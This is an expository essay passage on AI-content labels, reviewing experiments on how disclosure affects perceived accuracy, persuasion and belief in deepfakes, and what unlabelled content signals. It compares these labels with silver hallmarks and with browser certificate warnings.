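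AI labels on text can have a similar effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes a mid-2024 experiment in which 3,861 British adults were shown an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The participants came from a panel of households picked at random from postal addresses, so the sample was more representative than the volunteer panels most such studies use. For about half the readers, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it, beside a small "AI" icon.

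Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six marking it down by a point. They were also less interested in learning about the policy. The researchers had expected the label to do more harm if they first told people what generative AI can do, but it did less. About half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the penalty may have shrunk as the technology became familiar.

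In an experiment published in 2026, Lin and Zhang tested 433 people on social media posts about science. Disclosing the use of AI made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. A rule meant to help readers could therefore mislead them, though the evidence is from one experiment.

*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a May 2026 review of 47 studies of AI disclosure in journalism, gives a wider and less alarming picture. Among the 28 studies with a clear result for credibility, the most common findings were no effect or an effect that varied with circumstances such as the topic or the form of the notice. The studies differ too much to combine into one estimate, but a label does not always make accurate news less credible.

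### Choosing the words

Some wordings imply dishonesty more strongly than others. In 2023 Ziv Epstein and others found that people connected "AI-generated" with AI content, as intended, but thought that "deepfake" and "manipulated" described content meant to mislead. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, nearly twice as much as "AI-generated". In their second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

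The wording made almost no difference in a later German test. In April 2025 Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts each, half with real news photographs, and asked whether the events had happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in AI pictures by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. The researchers suggest that people take any label as a general caution without considering its exact words. The text under both labels also mentioned AI, which may have made them seem more alike. If viewers treat the EU's icons the same way, they will pay little attention to the distinction between "generated" and "modified" that the Code's drafters worked out over two drafts.

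Published tests of the EU icons with ordinary viewers are hard to find. Wang and colleagues' test is one of the closest substitutes, but their label paired the letters "AI" with a full sentence, so the result does not show how people would understand the letters alone. Dilrukshi Gamage and others compared ten label designs in 2025. All ten led people to think that AI had made or edited the content, but trust in the label varied with its design. The European Commission could fill the gap cheaply by showing the three versions of its icon to a few hundred people and asking what each one means, a question as simple as the one Google asked about the padlock.

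Viewers can't tell from a label saying that AI made a picture of a flood whether there was a flood, however clearly the label is worded. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that a source label puts a thing in a category without offering evidence about the thing itself. A silver mark also names a category, but an assayer has tested the metal, and buyers want to know whether it is sterling.

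### Doubting a message and believing it anyway

A label can make people doubt a message without making it less persuasive. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans each about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). The participants then read a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of the policy. On average, their support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

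Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. The AI label changed the result by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Of those shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so participants had not overlooked it. Wang and colleagues also found that their label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but did not lower support for basic income.

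This outcome was more likely because the label called the AI an expert, the messages relied on evidence, and few Americans held firm views on the four policies. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, the version of the study published in 2026, cites experiments with AI conversations in which labels also made no significant difference.

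It is not a problem if a label fails to weaken a sound argument, because a good reason is just as good when a machine wrote it. Deepfakes are different because the evidence is false. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake video of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral wrong. Some were first warned that the video was a deepfake. The video still influenced the warned participants' judgement of the person, even when they believed the warning.

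*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, from August 2026, tested whether a warning works better when viewers are also given other reasons to distrust the person in the video. The video showed an alleged witness accusing someone else of a crime, and the added reasons did not strengthen the warning. An assay office that found substandard silver broke the article up, whereas a label leaves the fake in circulation. For the most damaging fakes, a platform would do more good by removing the video or showing it to fewer people.

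### What a missing label tells a reader

Most posts have no AI label, so it matters what people conclude when a label is missing. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 posts, of which 400 are AI-made. Platforms label 30% of the AI-made posts, close to what audits have found, and never label other posts by mistake. That makes 120 labelled posts and 880 unlabelled ones, and 280 of the unlabelled posts, or about 32%, are AI-made. A missing label should therefore lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a post is AI-made only from 40% to about 32%.

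If platforms labelled 90% of the AI posts, only 40 (about 6%) of the 640 unlabelled posts would be AI-made. A missing label would then be a useful sign that a post was not made with AI.

The absence of a label would be a poorer guide to deliberate deception. Suppose that 40 of the 400 AI posts, or 4% of all posts, are meant to deceive and that their makers keep them all unlabelled. These fakes make up 4.5% of the unlabelled posts when platforms label 30% of AI content, and just over 6% when platforms label 90%, because labelling the harmless AI posts shrinks the unlabelled group. Better labelling therefore makes an unlabelled post much less likely to be AI-made but slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake.

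Readers judge unlabelled content differently once they know about labels. When Gallegos and colleagues told participants nothing about a message's author, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen labels on some AI pictures found unlabelled pictures more authentic by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. The increase seemed to be mainly for genuine photographs, where it did no harm, but the study was too small to settle this.

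The extra trust did do harm in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, where people who had seen labels believed more of the false claims that came with real photographs. An old photograph of a riot with a new and false caption is a common kind of misinformation, and no AI label will apply to it. Explaining the scheme may not help much. Gordon Pennycook and others found the same effect in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on headlines, even after they told participants how the warnings worked. Marking the true headlines as "verified" removed the effect.

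People are also poor judges of whether a labelling scheme works. Among participants who saw a correct label on every AI picture, 67.3% wrongly said they had noticed AI pictures without one, and 48.9% wrongly thought that some photographs had a false label. The questions may have suggested these errors to them, but a platform that labelled everything correctly would probably still get complaints about labelling mistakes.

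A missing hallmark is much easier to interpret than a missing AI label. A shopper who knows the law can leave a shop that offers an unmarked gold ring, but no law yet gives viewers a similar reason to reject an unlabelled picture.

### Leaving the reading to dealers and software

Perhaps ordinary viewers do not need to understand AI marks. Few buyers could ever read a full set of hallmarks. Dealers and valuers read them, and a customer who didn't know what the lion mark meant still benefited if the dealer refused bad silver. This protection worked for silver because the dealer saw the goods before the customer did, could reject them, and broke the law by selling unmarked silver as genuine.

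Software can check marks on people's behalf, as web browsers do with certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has displayed "Not secure" on sites that do not encrypt their connection, and it blocks sites with invalid certificates behind a full-page warning, so users no longer have to know what a certificate is. Google could do this because nearly all honest sites had certificates. Hardly any photographs have Content Credentials, so a warning on every unsigned picture would appear almost everywhere and people would soon ignore it.

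Platforms are in the best position to do for pictures and video what dealers do for silver, but they do it badly. In the summer of 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that contained standard signals of AI origin, which should be easy for software to read. They also commonly stripped these signals from the files, leaving less for an expert to examine in a downloaded copy.

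Human experts usually identify deepfakes only after many people have seen them. The deepfakes that researchers identified in the same audit had a median of 160,000 views, and the platform had labelled only 33% of them. Trained people also disagree about what counts as a deepfake. Two annotators who independently judged the same posts disagreed on about one in six.

The reply is stronger for professional readers. A newsroom that gets the original file from a photographer can check the signature before publishing and can reject the picture. An insurer can do the same with photographs of a damaged car. Unlike someone who sees a cropped copy in a group chat, these readers have time, the original file, and money or reputation to lose if they are wrong.

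A platform can also use a mark without its viewers understanding it, for instance by refusing to run unlabelled deepfakes as advertisements. But if the platform turns the mark into a notice, viewers have to understand the notice. YouTube puts "Captured with a camera" in the description of some videos with valid Content Credentials. Viewers have to open the description to see this, and it would also be true of a video made by pointing a camera at a screen.
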